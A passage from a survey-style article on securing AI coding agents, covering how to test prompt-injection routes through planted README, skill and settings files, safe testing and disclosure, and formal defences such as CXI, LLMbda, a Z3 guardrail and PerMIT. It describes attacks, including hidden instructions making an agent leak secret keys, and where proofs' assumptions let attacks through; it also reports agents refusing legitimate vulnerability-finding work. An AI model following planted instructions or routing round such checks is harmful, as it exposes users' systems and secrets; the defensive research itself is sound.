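Tests for ordinary software flaws have a similar control. In *AuraForge* (2026), a paper on training coding agents to write secure code, a security test must fail on the vulnerable version of a program and pass on the repaired one. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) applies the same rule and uses a script in a fresh environment to decide the result, so the agent that wrote the test doesn't grade it. For a suspected handoff, a team could give the agent the same request in a copy of the project without the planted text. If the harmful effect still appears, the planted text didn't cause it.

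A model's refusal does not show that the harness blocks a route. Wang and colleagues gave the same request nine times to each of three Claude models in the same permissive harness. Haiku 4.5 issued the whole harmful sequence every time, Opus 4.7 usually issued the download but never went on to run the program, and Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. A tester who had used only Sonnet could have concluded that the route was closed, although the permissions allowed every step and the user would have been exposed after switching to Haiku.

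Many attacks fail without the agent refusing. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,629 runs of Gemini CLI and Qwen Code with malicious skills. The agents explicitly recognised a safety problem in 1.99% of those runs. When an attack failed, the agent had usually overlooked the harmful step or mentioned it without committing to it, so a team can't count on the same attack failing next time.

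An AI agent used as the tester may also refuse. In *MobileCybench* (2026), which measures how well agents find vulnerabilities in mobile apps, two agents built on Claude Code produced 86 refusals across 66 runs. The researchers logged these separately, since an agent that declines to look for a flaw hasn't shown that the flaw is absent. They searched for the provider's exact refusal message because the word "refused" also appears in ordinary connection errors.

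In some tests, the attack never takes place. Shaw audited an existing benchmark and found that 39 of its 43 planted texts had never reached the agent. The harness reported no error and counted each run as an attack trial anyway. *AuraForge* never treats set-up errors, missing dependencies, lost connections or infrastructure timeouts as evidence about security. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* requires a set of tests that can't run to fail instead of being skipped. Shaw also tested a small model that could not produce valid tool calls and recorded its security as unmeasurable, because calling it secure would have mistaken the model's incompetence for the effect of a defence.

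Faulty scoring can exaggerate a danger too. The benchmark that Shaw audited counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the user's own task required that tool. On 258 recorded runs, this method gave a success rate of 21.7%. Checking what the agent had done with the tool lowered the rate to 1.2%.

One run is rarely enough to test a suspected route, because the same model can behave differently on the same task. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) studied the instruction files that projects keep for agents. About one in seven pairs of completions differed in security, but with only one completion per task, the researchers couldn't tell whether the files were responsible. They warn that a small measured effect doesn't mean the files are harmless.

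Repeated failures also leave some doubt about whether a route works. With one of Shaw's defences in place, none of the 43 attacks succeeded, but the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate ran up to 8.2%, and nobody had adapted the attacks to that defence. A candidate route that fails every test should therefore stay on the team's list as unconfirmed, with a note of the versions, settings and models tested.

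### Precautions

A successful test of one of these routes runs unwanted code, so the team must first make sure the code can't do damage. Shaw used mock tools and invented records, and Shah and Kathrotia kept all network traffic on the test machine. Wang and colleagues, whose harness let agents issue real commands, say the harness must run inside an external sandbox with restricted network access and no long-lived credentials. They describe its own check on outgoing traffic as a tripwire and say nobody should rely on it as a boundary.

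Testing a handoff requires an isolated machine that runs both the agent and the editor or build tool that acts on the file. Sharing a folder with the developer's real computer would break that isolation, because a program there could act on the planted file.

The test code only has to leave a harmless marker, like the output of Day and colleagues' script. A canary token serves the same purpose for data theft, without putting a real password at risk.

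Permission is simplest to settle when a team tests its own project on its own machine. But most coding agents depend on a vendor's servers, and often on public services, and the team has no right to attack either. Planted text can also affect strangers if their agents read it. When Lee and colleagues tested a route that begins with a hostile issue report, they put the report in a private repository.

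If the flaw is in the vendor's product, the team should report it to the vendor before publishing details. Shaw withheld the full set of attacks until the final version of the paper, and Wang and colleagues removed the download address from the commands they printed. Shah and Kathrotia made two coordinated disclosures in July 2026. Anthropic acknowledged that tools on separate MCP servers could be chained and formed a working group on declaring what each tool may do. ClawHub, a registry of skills, added checks for multi-step chains.

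A vendor may also reply that the behaviour is intended. Some told Lee and colleagues this, largely because the user has to start the process by searching the web or cloning a repository. The route is then confirmed, but the vendor is unlikely to fix it, so the team will have to limit it through its own settings and working practices.

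## Turning the threat model into a formal model

Testing can confirm that an attack route works, but to rule one out, a team has to reason about every possible sequence of steps. That requires a more exact description of the system than a diagram gives, though the diagram and the assumptions about the adversary already contain most of the necessary information.

### States, transitions and goals

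Shah and Kathrotia describe the agent's surroundings as a state, S = (F, E, M). F is the workspace's files, E is the environment variables, and M is the context the model has accumulated. At turn t the agent takes an action a(t), such as a tool call, and a function δ gives the next state:

S(t+1) = δ(S(t), a(t))

In the failing-test example, reading a file copies part of F into M, and editing a file changes F. Running the test adds its output to M and may also change F. The formal model identifies each file by both its path and the operating system's internal number for it, which helps with Commey's problem of a name that leads to an unexpected object.

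The formula only includes actions by the agent. Applying a changed setting is an action by the editor, so a team that wants to represent handoffs must add transitions for the editor, Git and the build tool.

| Threat model | Formal model | Failing-test example |
|---|---|---|
| Files, environment variables and context | The state S = (F, E, M) | The cloned project, the shell's variables and the conversation |
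| Tool call | A transition that the agent chooses | An edit to the login code |
| Another program using the files | A transition that the agent does not choose | The editor applies a setting |
| Adversary | Control over part of the state | Some cloned files in F, and web text that reaches M |
| Trusted part | State or code that the adversary cannot alter directly | The developer's request and the operating system |
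| Control | A condition on a transition | Approval before an edit to the settings |
| Route | A sequence of transitions ending in a forbidden state | README, agent, settings file, editor |
| Security goal | A property of runs or of information flow | No unreviewed setting starts a program |

A run is one complete sequence of states and transitions. Some goals apply to each run separately. For example, "no program outside the sandbox uses a changed settings file before the developer has reviewed it" fails if any run breaks it. Other goals limit influence, such as "text in the README never determines which command runs". A single run can't show whether the README determined the command, because the agent might have chosen the same command anyway. The analyst has to compare runs that differ only in the README. Noninterference is the strictest goal of this kind.

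*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) derives a goal of each kind for an agent that manages a calendar. In the paper's example, the agent moves a work meeting that clashes with a medical appointment, and its email to colleagues reveals what the appointment is for, even though nobody has attacked the system.

The first step is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety-engineering method common in aviation. The analyst lists the people affected and what each of them values, restates each value as a possible loss, and looks for behaviour that could cause those losses. For the calendar agent, this produces two requirements: emails must not reveal private information, and attendees must hear promptly about changes.

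The requirement to keep event details private becomes an information-flow rule. Event details are private to people who aren't attending, anything derived from private data is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private to its recipient. The requirement to notify attendees becomes a rule about order, under which the agent must send each attendee one email directly after every change to an event. A program outside the agent would check each tool call against such rules, which can forbid a step, require it, permit it silently or refer it to the user.

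Doshi and colleagues modelled this scheme in Alloy, a language whose analyser checks every run up to a chosen length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found a run in which private data leaked into an email. With the rules, it found no violations, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify people.

Sensible rules can conflict, so it is important to check that useful runs remain. One cautious option in the paper forbids the agent from sending email after it has listed the calendar's events. If a team combined this with the rule requiring an email after every change, an agent that had listed the events and moved one would have no permitted next step.

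The Alloy result applies to a model with bounded runs, and Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would intercept real tool calls. They deliberately chose a narrow agent because it is hard to write precise requirements for a general one, and coding agents are much closer to general agents.

### The CXI rule

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (July 2026) presents CXI, a system for agents that must read hostile text and still act. CXI addresses "authority laundering", in which text that should serve only as evidence ends up selecting or authorising an action. For example, an agent may use a test log to identify the file that failed, but the log shouldn't determine which tool the agent uses or whether a change is marked as approved.

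The paper calls anything an attacker can write or influence writable context, W. This includes issues, README files, logs and package metadata. The protected fields, X, are the parts of a tool call that select, authorise or direct an effect, such as the tool's name, the file path and the approval status. The central rule is:

W ↛ X unless W → D → X

D is an authorised, typed release, meaning a value of a narrow type that trusted code has checked and issued for one field. In the failing-test example, the model reads the log and proposes a path, which still counts as writable context even though the model wrote it. Trusted code resolves the path against the repository, checks that it is within the permitted scope, and issues a release for the path field of that edit. The agent can't reuse the release to choose a build target. The word "approved" in the log can't fill the approval field, because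 that field requires a reference to a genuine approval.

The rule covers influence as well as copied text. If hostile text led the model to pick a tool, the choice came from W, even if the tool's name came from a trusted list. A summary of the text is still W. The agent may quote the text in a comment, but the quote counts as W for any bot that acts on it.

Anything in a model's context might influence anything it writes, so CXI needs a way to keep W from influencing the protected fields. In the reference design, the model generates each protected field from a separate prompt that contains only trusted material and releases valid for that field. The faster versions in the evaluation provide weaker evidence of separation. With a hosted model, the harness can control what it sends but can't inspect what happens inside the model.

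A similar rule covers whether the agent makes the call at all, since hostile text could otherwise make it repeat a legitimate action or run one at the wrong moment. CXI's gate, the program that admits or rejects each call, uses up a permission tied to one exact action, which would stop an agent from committing twice on a single approval.

### Why patches and build files carry effects

A file path is short and has a fixed form, so trusted code can check it. A patch (a set of changes to files) is harder to handle. It often has to depend on untrusted text, such as the bug report or test log that describes the problem, so a strict ban on W would stop the agent from fixing anything. A patch can also do harm, because other programs may run what it changes, such as test code or the scripts in a package manifest.

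CXI therefore treats patches, file bodies, build and package files, shell commands and database queries as carrying effects, unless a validator limits what they can do. Permission to write to a path doesn't cover what is written there. For a patch, trusted code works out the exact change to the repository, including the starting version, the paths, the old and new contents, and any links. A validator then accepts or rejects that change. The paper's validator rejects changes that add install hooks, disable continuous integration or reach forbidden paths.

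The authorisation is valid only for that change to that version of the repository, so it becomes void if anyone edits the patch afterwards or applies it elsewhere. The gate allows an action only if the authorisations for its fields, its effect and the call all refer to that same action.

This scheme offers limited protection against handoffs. When a validator accepts a new test file, it authorises a change to the repository, but the code has its main effect later, when the test runner executes it. CXI doesn't check whether an authorised effect is desirable, and its guarantee excludes any program that acts without passing through the gate, as an editor usually does when it applies a changed setting. CXI's protection against handoffs therefore depends on whether the validator's author knew which files control other programs' behaviour. An inventory by consumer provides that information.

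### Testing the gate

In a test of 400 episodes on code repositories, the agent completed its task safely in 231. Another 73 failed because the harness couldn't parse the model's output. In 61, the effect wasn't authorised, and in the remaining 35, an authorised action ran but didn't accomplish the task. No unauthorised field, effect or call got through.

A gate that works as designed should let nothing unauthorised through, so the absence of escapes is mainly evidence that the software applies its rules correctly. The score also defines "authorised" by the written policy. The clearest drawback is that 61 episodes received no authorisation, although some of those refusals may have been correct.

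Separate trials suggest that the gate is needed. In 300 hostile cases, open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had to choose between an authorised and an unauthorised action, and they chose the unauthorised one 196 times. Stating the policy in the prompt reduced this to 67. In 192 constructed cases, checking only that tool calls were well formed let an unauthorised action run every time.

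Someone also has to write the policy. The one in the evaluation covered 149 fields across 24 tools and other endpoints. An initial audit found 18 problems, including payloads that the policy had failed to mark as carrying effects. A team writing its first policy would probably make similar mistakes.

### The access matrix

CXI decides on one action at a time. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) uses an access matrix to study whether a series of permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one. The matrix has a row for each subject, such as a user or process, and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object.

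Commands change the matrix. A command checks that certain rights are present, then performs steps such as entering or deleting a right or creating an object. In the paper's example, Sam creates two files and gives Joe the right to execute one and read the other.

A command leaks a right if it adds the right to a cell that didn't contain it. A starting matrix is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands from that matrix leaks the right. Leaks aren't always bad, since ordinary file sharing causes them, so the analyst asks about a right that shouldn't spread, such as the right to change the editor's settings.

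Harrison and colleagues proved that this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system. Their proof uses a matrix to simulate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer with an endless tape. Each tape cell becomes a subject, and an "own" right links each subject to the next. The tape's symbols and the machine's current state become rights, and commands carry out the machine's moves. One chosen right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can predict for every machine. For at least one fixed set of commands, no algorithm can answer the question for every starting matrix.

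The question becomes decidable if commands can't create anything. It is then PSPACE-complete, and the known general methods for solving such problems can take exponential time. It is also decidable if every command performs only one step, but Harrison and colleagues considered such systems unrealistic.

*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, corrects two errors in the 1976 paper. The first is in a proof about one-step commands, which ignored deletions. A deletion can empty a cell that a later command refills, and that counts as a leak. The second is in converting a question about one object into a question about any object. The undecidability result still holds, and the paper shows that it also holds for a particular subject, object and right. Threat modellers usually ask about such a particular case, for instance whether this contributor could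 gain the right to change that file.

The result does not hold for every access control scheme. In discretionary access control, owners decide who may use their files. *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control* (Li and Tripunitara, 2005) calls it a myth that safety is undecidable in such systems, and gives an algorithm that decides it for one well-known scheme in time cubic in the input size.

The 1976 paper by Harrison and colleagues removes trusted subjects from the matrix before the analysis. Li and Tripunitara object that an attacker could still use a trusted subject as an intermediary, so they keep it in the matrix and assume only that it never initiates a change. Even this assumption may not hold for an editor, which may start a program by itself after reading a setting. A team should include the editor's automatic actions in the model, even if it trusts the company that makes the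 editor.

### Take-grant graphs

The take-grant model restricts the rules enough to make the question easy to answer. It is a graph whose arrows show which rights each subject or object has over another. A subject with the "take" right over a node can acquire any right that node holds, and a subject with the "grant" right over a node can give it any right the subject holds. Subjects can also create new objects and remove rights.

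*The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* (Bishop, 1988) sets out when a right can spread. Somebody must already hold it, and suitable patterns of take and grant arrows must link that holder to the recipient. An algorithm can check this in time proportional to the size of the graph, even if the number of new objects is unlimited. According to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, a computer security textbook chapter, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system with this property in 1976, the same year as the undecidability result.

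Bishop analyses the movement of information separately from the movement of rights, because information can reach subjects that a right can't. If one subject writes a file and another reads it, information can pass from the first to the second. If the second can then pass information to a third, information can also pass from the first to the third.

These rules find the editor route in the failing-test example in three steps:

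1. An outsider writes the README and the agent reads it, so information can pass from the outsider to the agent.
2. The agent writes the settings file and the editor reads it, so information can pass from the agent to the editor.
3. Together, these flows let information pass from the outsider to the editor.

The outsider never gains the right to change the settings file. Someone who analyses only rights could therefore miss the route and conclude that the file is safe.

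The graph shows only that information could flow. A team has to test whether a sentence in the README can make the agent write a working setting. The rules also treat a program that displays a file the same as one that executes it, so the team has to mark the difference itself, much as CXI marks payloads that carry effects.

The undecidability result means that no route-tracing tool can certify every possible system. A team may still be able to find a route, or prove that a particular configuration has none. Harrison and colleagues wrote that the result "should not dampen the spirits" of people verifying operating systems, who would have to consider restricted or individual cases.

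Ruling out a route can be harder than finding one. If the model contains a route, a search through ever longer sequences of steps will eventually find it, and listing its steps is enough to show that it exists. If there is no route, the search may never end.

A team that wants a definite "no" on whether an attack route exists must simplify the model. It can limit the length of runs, as Doshi and colleagues did, but may then miss a longer route. Or it can use a graph of who reads and writes what, which will include some routes that don't work in practice. The graph is probably the better starting point for a single project because it is quick to check and false alarms are easier to correct than omissions.

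### How threat analysis and formal work connect

Doshi and colleagues turn a hazard analysis directly into formal rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) starts instead from eleven real attacks on agents and matches them to five established security principles. All eleven violated secure information flow. According to the paper's summary table, six violated least privilege (giving a component only the permissions it needs) and three violated complete mediation. Two involved tampering with trusted parts of the system, and two involved human error.

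In one attack, instructions hidden in a code file made Claude Code send secret keys to an outsider, using a network command it could run without approval. The paper attributes this to failures of least privilege and information flow, but not of complete mediation, presumably because the permission check worked and the policy allowed the command.

Matching attacks to the principles they violated involves judgement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists least privilege among the principles violated by an attack on ChatGPT's memory feature, but leaves it out of the summary table. The matching was also done after the attacks, so it is better evidence that the principles describe them than that developers could have applied the principles in time. The paper acknowledges that enforcing a policy doesn't show that the policy is right. It also treats translating a user's plain-language request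 into a formal policy, and updating that policy as the task changes, as an open research problem.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers from 2023 to 2026, sorted them into 17 categories and found few citations between categories. None of the five papers on isolation or the six on access control compared the two approaches on a shared benchmark. Two other groups studied much the same flaw, in which a system checks something once and still relies on that check after the thing has changed. One group studied files and web pages, the other studied descriptions of MCP tools, and neither cited the other.

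Rashidi also found that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumed an honest policy author, and none addressed errors in writing the policy. The 18 problems in CXI's audit suggest this omission is serious.

The claim about citations is harder to check than the categories. Rashidi released a data file that records each paper's category and the underlying flaw it addresses, but the survey's description of the file doesn't mention citation links. The survey also covers only work from 2023 onward, so it can't show how recent work relates to the theory of the 1970s.

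The CXI paper cites OWASP's entry on prompt injection, Hardy's confused deputy and early work on information flow, so it draws on both threat catalogues and formal security. It doesn't cite take-grant or the access matrix, though Bishop's paper cites the latter. Tracing a route through a workspace closely resembles following information through a take-grant graph, but these citations don't show that one method came from the other.

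## What the proofs establish and what they assume

Some agent designs come with a proof that they rule out a whole class of attack. Three such proofs appeared in 2026, and each assumes conditions that a coding agent's workspace may not meet.

### Labels on data

Much of this work uses information-flow control, which labels each piece of data and uses the label to restrict where the data may go. A confidentiality label records who may see the data, and an integrity label records how much to trust it. When a program combines two values, the result takes on the restrictions of both, so a text that mixes a password with a stranger's web page is both secret and untrusted. The harness can then refuse to run a command built from untrusted text without judging whether the text looks malicious.

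CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES brought this approach to language-model agents in 2025. As Girrens and Wang explain in *SPA* (2026), CaMeL has one model turn the user's request into a program before any untrusted material arrives. A second model reads that material but can't call tools or change the program. Each value carries a record of its origin and permitted readers, and each tool has a policy that checks those records. FIDES lets the planning model alternate between reasoning and using tools. The model's context takes on the labels of everything it has read, and FIDES blocks any tool call those labels don't permit.

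Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, identify two ways for secrets to escape CaMeL's tracking. First, if a program changes a variable only when a bank balance is high, CaMeL marks the variable as secret when the change happens but not when the program skips it, although skipping it reveals just as much. Second, CaMeL retries failed programs from ordinary Python code that doesn't track labels. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. CaMeL has no theorem ruling out such leaks. FIDES has a noninterference theorem, but it covers only a single fixed agent loop, and its secrecy guarantee deliberately excludes what a program's choice of steps can reveal.

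### The LLMbda theorem

Garby and colleagues developed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Its programs can prompt a model, run the reply as code, and copy or clear a conversation. The conversation has a label too, so once a program has sent untrusted text to the model, the whole conversation is untrusted, and so is any code the model writes in reply.

The main theorem is a form of noninterference, the property that changing untrusted inputs cannot change protected outputs. It covers all programs in the language that don't relabel data, including those a model writes while the agent is running.

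Take two starting points, x₀ and x₁, that differ only in data hidden from an observer at level m. To study integrity, choose an observer who sees only trusted values, and let the starting points differ in the text of a README. A model's replies vary, so each starting point leads to a range of visible results with certain probabilities, μ₀ and μ₁. In simplified notation, the theorem is:

x₀ ∼ₘ x₁ ⇒ μ₀ ⌣ μ₁

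The left side means that the starting points look the same to the observer. The right side means that μ₀ and μ₁ are compatible, which is to say that some third set of probabilities, ω, sums to at most 1 and is at least as high as both for every result.

The theorem doesn't require μ₀ and μ₁ to be equal, because the README may still affect whether a run finishes, for instance by triggering a label check that stops it. This exception makes the property termination-insensitive. Suppose that with one README, 90% of runs finish with the agent's trusted result being "run the tests", and the rest never finish. With another README, the result is the same but only 60% of runs finish. The theorem allows this, since ω can assign 90% to that result. If the second README instead led to "delete the branch" in 90% of runs, ω would have to assign 90% to each result, for a total of 180%, so the theorem rules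 this out.

The effect of hidden data is therefore limited. The distance between μ₀ and μ₁ (half the total difference in their probabilities) can't exceed the average share of unfinished runs. In the permitted example, the distance is 15% and the limit is 25%. If every run finishes, μ₀ and μ₁ must be identical.

The proof uses an altered run of the program that skips every step depending on hidden data and puts an empty value in its place. The altered run can't depend on the hidden data, so it gives the same probabilities, ω, for x₀ and x₁. Skipping a step can't stop a run from finishing, so ω is at least as high as both μ₀ and μ₁.

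The proof assistant Lean checked this theorem and two others. One shows that using "endorse", an operation that relabels untrusted data as trusted, can't cause secrets to leak. The other shows that the interpreter, the program that runs LLMbda agents, produces each result with exactly the probability that the theory assigns. That proof assumes that the model's replies are independent draws from a fixed distribution for each conversation.

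### The guardrail proof

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as the adversary and assumes that it knows every security rule. The model must propose each action in a fixed format, and ordinary code translates the proposal into a logical formula. The solver Z3 then checks whether the formula is consistent with the system's current state and the security rules, and the guardrail blocks the action if it is not.

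The theorem has a simple form. If the initial state s₀ satisfies the rules, and every action passes through the guardrail, then every state the agent can reach satisfies them:

s₀ ⊨ Φ ⇒ sₖ ⊨ Φ for every step k

The proof is by induction. Suppose the state is safe after k steps. If the guardrail blocks the next action, the state doesn't change, so it is still safe. If the guardrail permits it, the next state is safe because the formula included the rules, and because Wu and colleagues assume that the action does only what its formula describes.

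One of the paper's examples is an agent with a daily payment limit of 500. If it tries to make three payments of 200, the third would bring the total to 600, which contradicts the limit. A check that considered each payment separately would allow all three.

Z3 checks individual actions while the agent runs, but the proof of the theorem is in prose and no machine has checked it. The paper invokes Gödel's and Turing's results on the limits of logic and computation, but the proof does not depend on them. It is an ordinary argument that each permitted step preserves a property.

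### PerMIT's two integrity theorems

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) protects an agent's persistent memory, the information it keeps between sessions. An injection stored there can lie dormant until a later session makes it useful to the attacker.

In PerMIT, everything from tools, files and web pages enters memory as untrusted. The main model sees only a handle, which refers to the content without revealing it. A separate model with no tools can search the content. To release a value, the user, another language model or both must accept it at a gate that displays the exact text and its intended use. Acceptance creates a trusted copy.

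The first theorem, Action Integrity, concerns sensitive tools, meaning those whose calls have effects. For every call to such a tool t with an argument v:

v ∈ T or (v, t) ∈ E

T is the set of values the user has typed, and E is the set of value-tool pairs the gatekeeper has accepted. The proof is again by induction. Storing untrusted content adds nothing to either set, only the gatekeeper's acceptance adds to E, and no operation lets other values reach a sensitive tool.

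Reasoning Integrity compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same typed input, random choices and schedule but different untrusted content:

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⇒ B(ρ₁) = B(ρ₂)

DT is the display transcript, a full record of what the gate displayed and what the gatekeeper decided. B is the agent's behaviour, including its tool calls. The proof compares the two runs step by step. As long as their transcripts match, the model receives the same replies in both and so takes the same next step. Untrusted content can therefore affect the agent only by changing the transcript. The theorem doesn't protect against an attack that the gatekeeper has accepted.

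Lean checked both theorems for a single user and for runs of any length. It checked the approval of several values at once only as a separate component. The results about sharing memory between users rest on written proofs. Preparing the Lean version led to three corrections to the design. Before one of them, the main model would have received an acknowledgement whenever the user pasted text, so a paste could have changed its behaviour without appearing in the transcript.

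Both theorems assume that labels depend only on where data came from, that stored data never changes, and that the gate displays exactly what it will release. Action Integrity also assumes that the gatekeeper accepts a value only if the user intends that exact value for that tool.

### Programs outside the proofs

The experiments in these papers mainly involve bank payments, a simulated company network and assistants with long-term memory, so applying the theorems to a coding workspace takes some interpretation. The table covers four routes.

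| Route | LLMbda | Guardrail | PerMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model requests a harmful shell command | Blocks it if the shell tool requires trusted text | Blocks it if the rules describe the harm | Requires someone to have typed or accepted the exact command |
| A permitted test run executes planted code | Checks the command, not the files | Assumes that the formula covers every effect | Checks the command, not the files |
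| The harness starts Git in the background | Outside the program | Breaks the condition that every action passes through the guardrail | Outside the memory interface |
| The editor applies a setting that the agent wrote | Can check only the edit | Can check only the edit | Can check only the edit |

In the test-runner case, a theorem can hold while the attack succeeds. If the user types the test command, LLMbda and PerMIT both treat it as trusted and it passes their checks, but the harmful code is in a file the command doesn't mention. Garby and colleagues acknowledge assuming that all data sources are inside the program. In their experiments, even the bank and its files were LLMbda functions. A real test runner reads the project from disk, where the files carry no labels.

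The guardrail can approve a test run that breaks a rule against network access. A consistent formula shows only that the action, the current state and the rules could all hold together. That is enough for a payment, because the formula fixes the new total. But whether a test run contacts the network depends on the project's code. If the formula leaves this open, Z3 can satisfy the rule by treating the tests as offline.

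The background Git calls behind the GitSpawn flaws are further from what the theorems cover, because the harness makes them without the model requesting them. In goose, for example, the call never reached the permission system. The guardrail theorem doesn't apply to such an agent, because the agent doesn't meet the theorem's condition.

When the agent writes a file that another program later acts on, the theorems can at most control the edit. Writing a file has an effect, so PerMIT would presumably treat the editing tool as sensitive, and someone would have to accept the exact text of every edit the agent composed. If they accepted a harmful settings file, the editor could act on it and Action Integrity would still hold. The guardrail proof covers only the agent's own actions, so its induction doesn't include the editor's. CXI's guarantee also excludes programs like the editor.

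### Who vouches for policies and releases

All three proofs take the security policy as given. In LLMbda, developers have to label data sources correctly and put checks on sensitive tools. Experts write the guardrail's rules, and Wu and colleagues concede that the system proves compliance with those rules "rather than the absence of unsafe behaviors". If nobody has written a rule about editor settings, the guardrail will allow a dangerous change to them. Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL similarly depends on someone writing a correct policy for each tool.

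Even a good policy has to let some untrusted data through. In the failing-test example, the agent reads the test output before it decides which files to open. Under strict labels, that output makes the conversation untrusted, and the agent can then no longer use any tool that requires trusted input. Girrens and Wang measured how label checks affect task completion in their own system, SPA, on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark for agents. Without any attack, SPA completed 53.0% of tasks with the checks off and 29.0% with them on. Most of the loss came from plans that passed untrusted tool output to an action requiring trusted data, as plans for fixing a bug usually do.

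LLMbda allows such releases through the endorse operation. Garby and colleagues' test agent writes its plan, including any endorsements, before it sees untrusted data. If a model writes code after reading untrusted text, endorsements in that code have no effect, because the results keep the label of the conversation that produced them. This protection fails if an earlier endorsement has marked the text as trusted.

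Attacks on this agent succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In both, the user had asked it to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent endorsed the attacker's payment details, so they passed the check. Without endorsements, the attack failed, but one model completed only 30 of 48 ordinary runs instead of 36.

The labels only partly explain the low number of successful attacks. In about two thirds of the task and attack combinations, the attack needed a tool call or file access that the agent's plan would never include, so planning before reading was generally enough to stop it. A coding agent that chooses each step after reading the last result would lose much of that protection.

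If an agent may endorse only one of eight fixed categories, an attacker who controls the choice gains at most three bits of influence. Account numbers and patches have no such small limit. Garby and colleagues argue that the user's decision to delegate a payment justifies endorsing payment details from a file. That is reasonable, but the proof then assumes that the user has judged the file trustworthy.

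PerMIT similarly relies on the gatekeeper's judgement. In tests on four models, a gate that accepted everything let 0% to 10% of attacks succeed, depending on the model. None succeeded when language models made the decisions, but the theorems don't guarantee that such a gatekeeper will judge correctly. A human gatekeeper may tire of the prompts, as Anthropic warns about approvals in general.

An acceptance in PerMIT covers a value and a tool, not the purpose, the time or the other arguments in the call. A user could approve a recipient for one message and an attachment for another, and the agent could later combine them without asking. When users share memory, enough acceptances by other people can replace the user's own. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a poisoned entry has at most a 0.9% chance of passing per attempt, but this figure depends on how often they assume honest reviewers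 notice the poison.

### From the model to the deployed software

Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions describe the installed software. Jiang and colleagues say that Lean's check covers the formal statements, "not the correspondence between that model and a deployed harness". They also list ten differences between the design in the paper and the version in Lean. For example, if a call with several arguments fails partway, the design keeps trusted copies of the values already accepted, while the Lean version doesn't. A written argument connects the two versions.

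LLMbda has a smaller gap, because the interpreter that Lean checked is also the program that calls the model. The code that sends the request over the network is outside the proof, which treats it as an unknown function that returns text. Replacing the simulated bank with real tools would add more unverified software.

The gap is widest for the guardrail. Its prototype uses prompts and a parser to put the model's intentions into the fixed format, and Wu and colleagues expect people to audit the translation into logic by hand. If the translation is wrong, Z3 may correctly approve a formula that doesn't describe the real action. In the payment tests, the guardrail made the right decision every time for five models, while a sixth produced no valid runs. Wu and colleagues say these tests illustrate the mechanism and don't measure its security statistically.

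Outsiders would also have trouble checking the Lean work for themselves. When the papers appeared, both teams offered their Lean code only on request.

### Whether naming the assumptions is enough

A defender of these proofs can reply that every security measure rests on assumptions, and that a proof at least makes them explicit. If PerMIT's assumptions hold, untrusted memory can influence the agent only through recorded displays and decisions, so a reviewer knows to examine those records. The assumptions can also help explain known flaws. The misleading prompt in GhostApproval is the kind of mismatch that PerMIT's assumption about the display excludes. GitSpawn violated the guardrail's condition that every action passes through the check.

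This reply is convincing when an assumption is specific enough to test. A tester can compare what a gate displays with what it releases, but testing whether a user intended to approve a particular value is much harder. Wu and colleagues also state explicitly their assumption that a formula describes everything an action does, but meeting that assumption for a test runner would require solving most of the original problem.

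A general assumption also doesn't identify which programs matter on a particular machine. Garby and colleagues assume that all data sources are inside the program, which rules out an editor, Git and a build tool that read the workspace directly. Readers will recognise this only if they already know that those programs use the project's files.

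## Rating likelihood and impact for one deployment

Tests and proofs help a team establish which routes exist, but the team still needs to know which matter most on its own machines. General severity scores such as CVSS describe a flaw wherever it occurs. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) adapts a risk assessment guide by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to rate what could go wrong in one deployment.

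### From assets to a risk score

The analyst starts with a data flow diagram and lists the assets on it, such as databases and credentials. The analyst then chooses threat sources, the people or accidents that could cause harm, and leaves out anyone who has no motive or no way in. For each asset, the system's owner rates the damage to the business if a threat source exposed it, altered it or made it unavailable. Low impact means limited damage and a quick recovery. Moderate impact means damage that takes noticeable effort to repair, and high impact means major losses from which recovery is slow or impossible.

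The serious combinations become impact scenarios, such as the theft of customer records from a database. Each scenario is the root of an attack tree. The next level lists the objectives an attacker must achieve, all of which are needed to cause the harm. The level below that lists general techniques for reaching each objective, and the last level lists vectors, which are concrete ways to use a technique in this system. For example, a support email with hidden instructions is a vector for indirect prompt injection.

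The analyst gives every vector two ratings. Capability fit compares the attacker's skill with the skill the vector requires. It is high if the attacker is skilled enough, moderate if they fall one level short and low if they fall two levels short. Residual success likelihood is the chance that the vector works despite the controls already in place. A table combines the two ratings:

| Capability fit | Low residual likelihood | Moderate residual likelihood | High residual likelihood |
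|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

Accidents involve no attacker, so the analyst estimates how likely the mistake is in itself, and the vector's likelihood can't exceed that estimate.

With low, moderate and high counted as 1, 2 and 3, the risk score R is:

L = minᵢ maxⱼ ℓᵢⱼ

R = L × I

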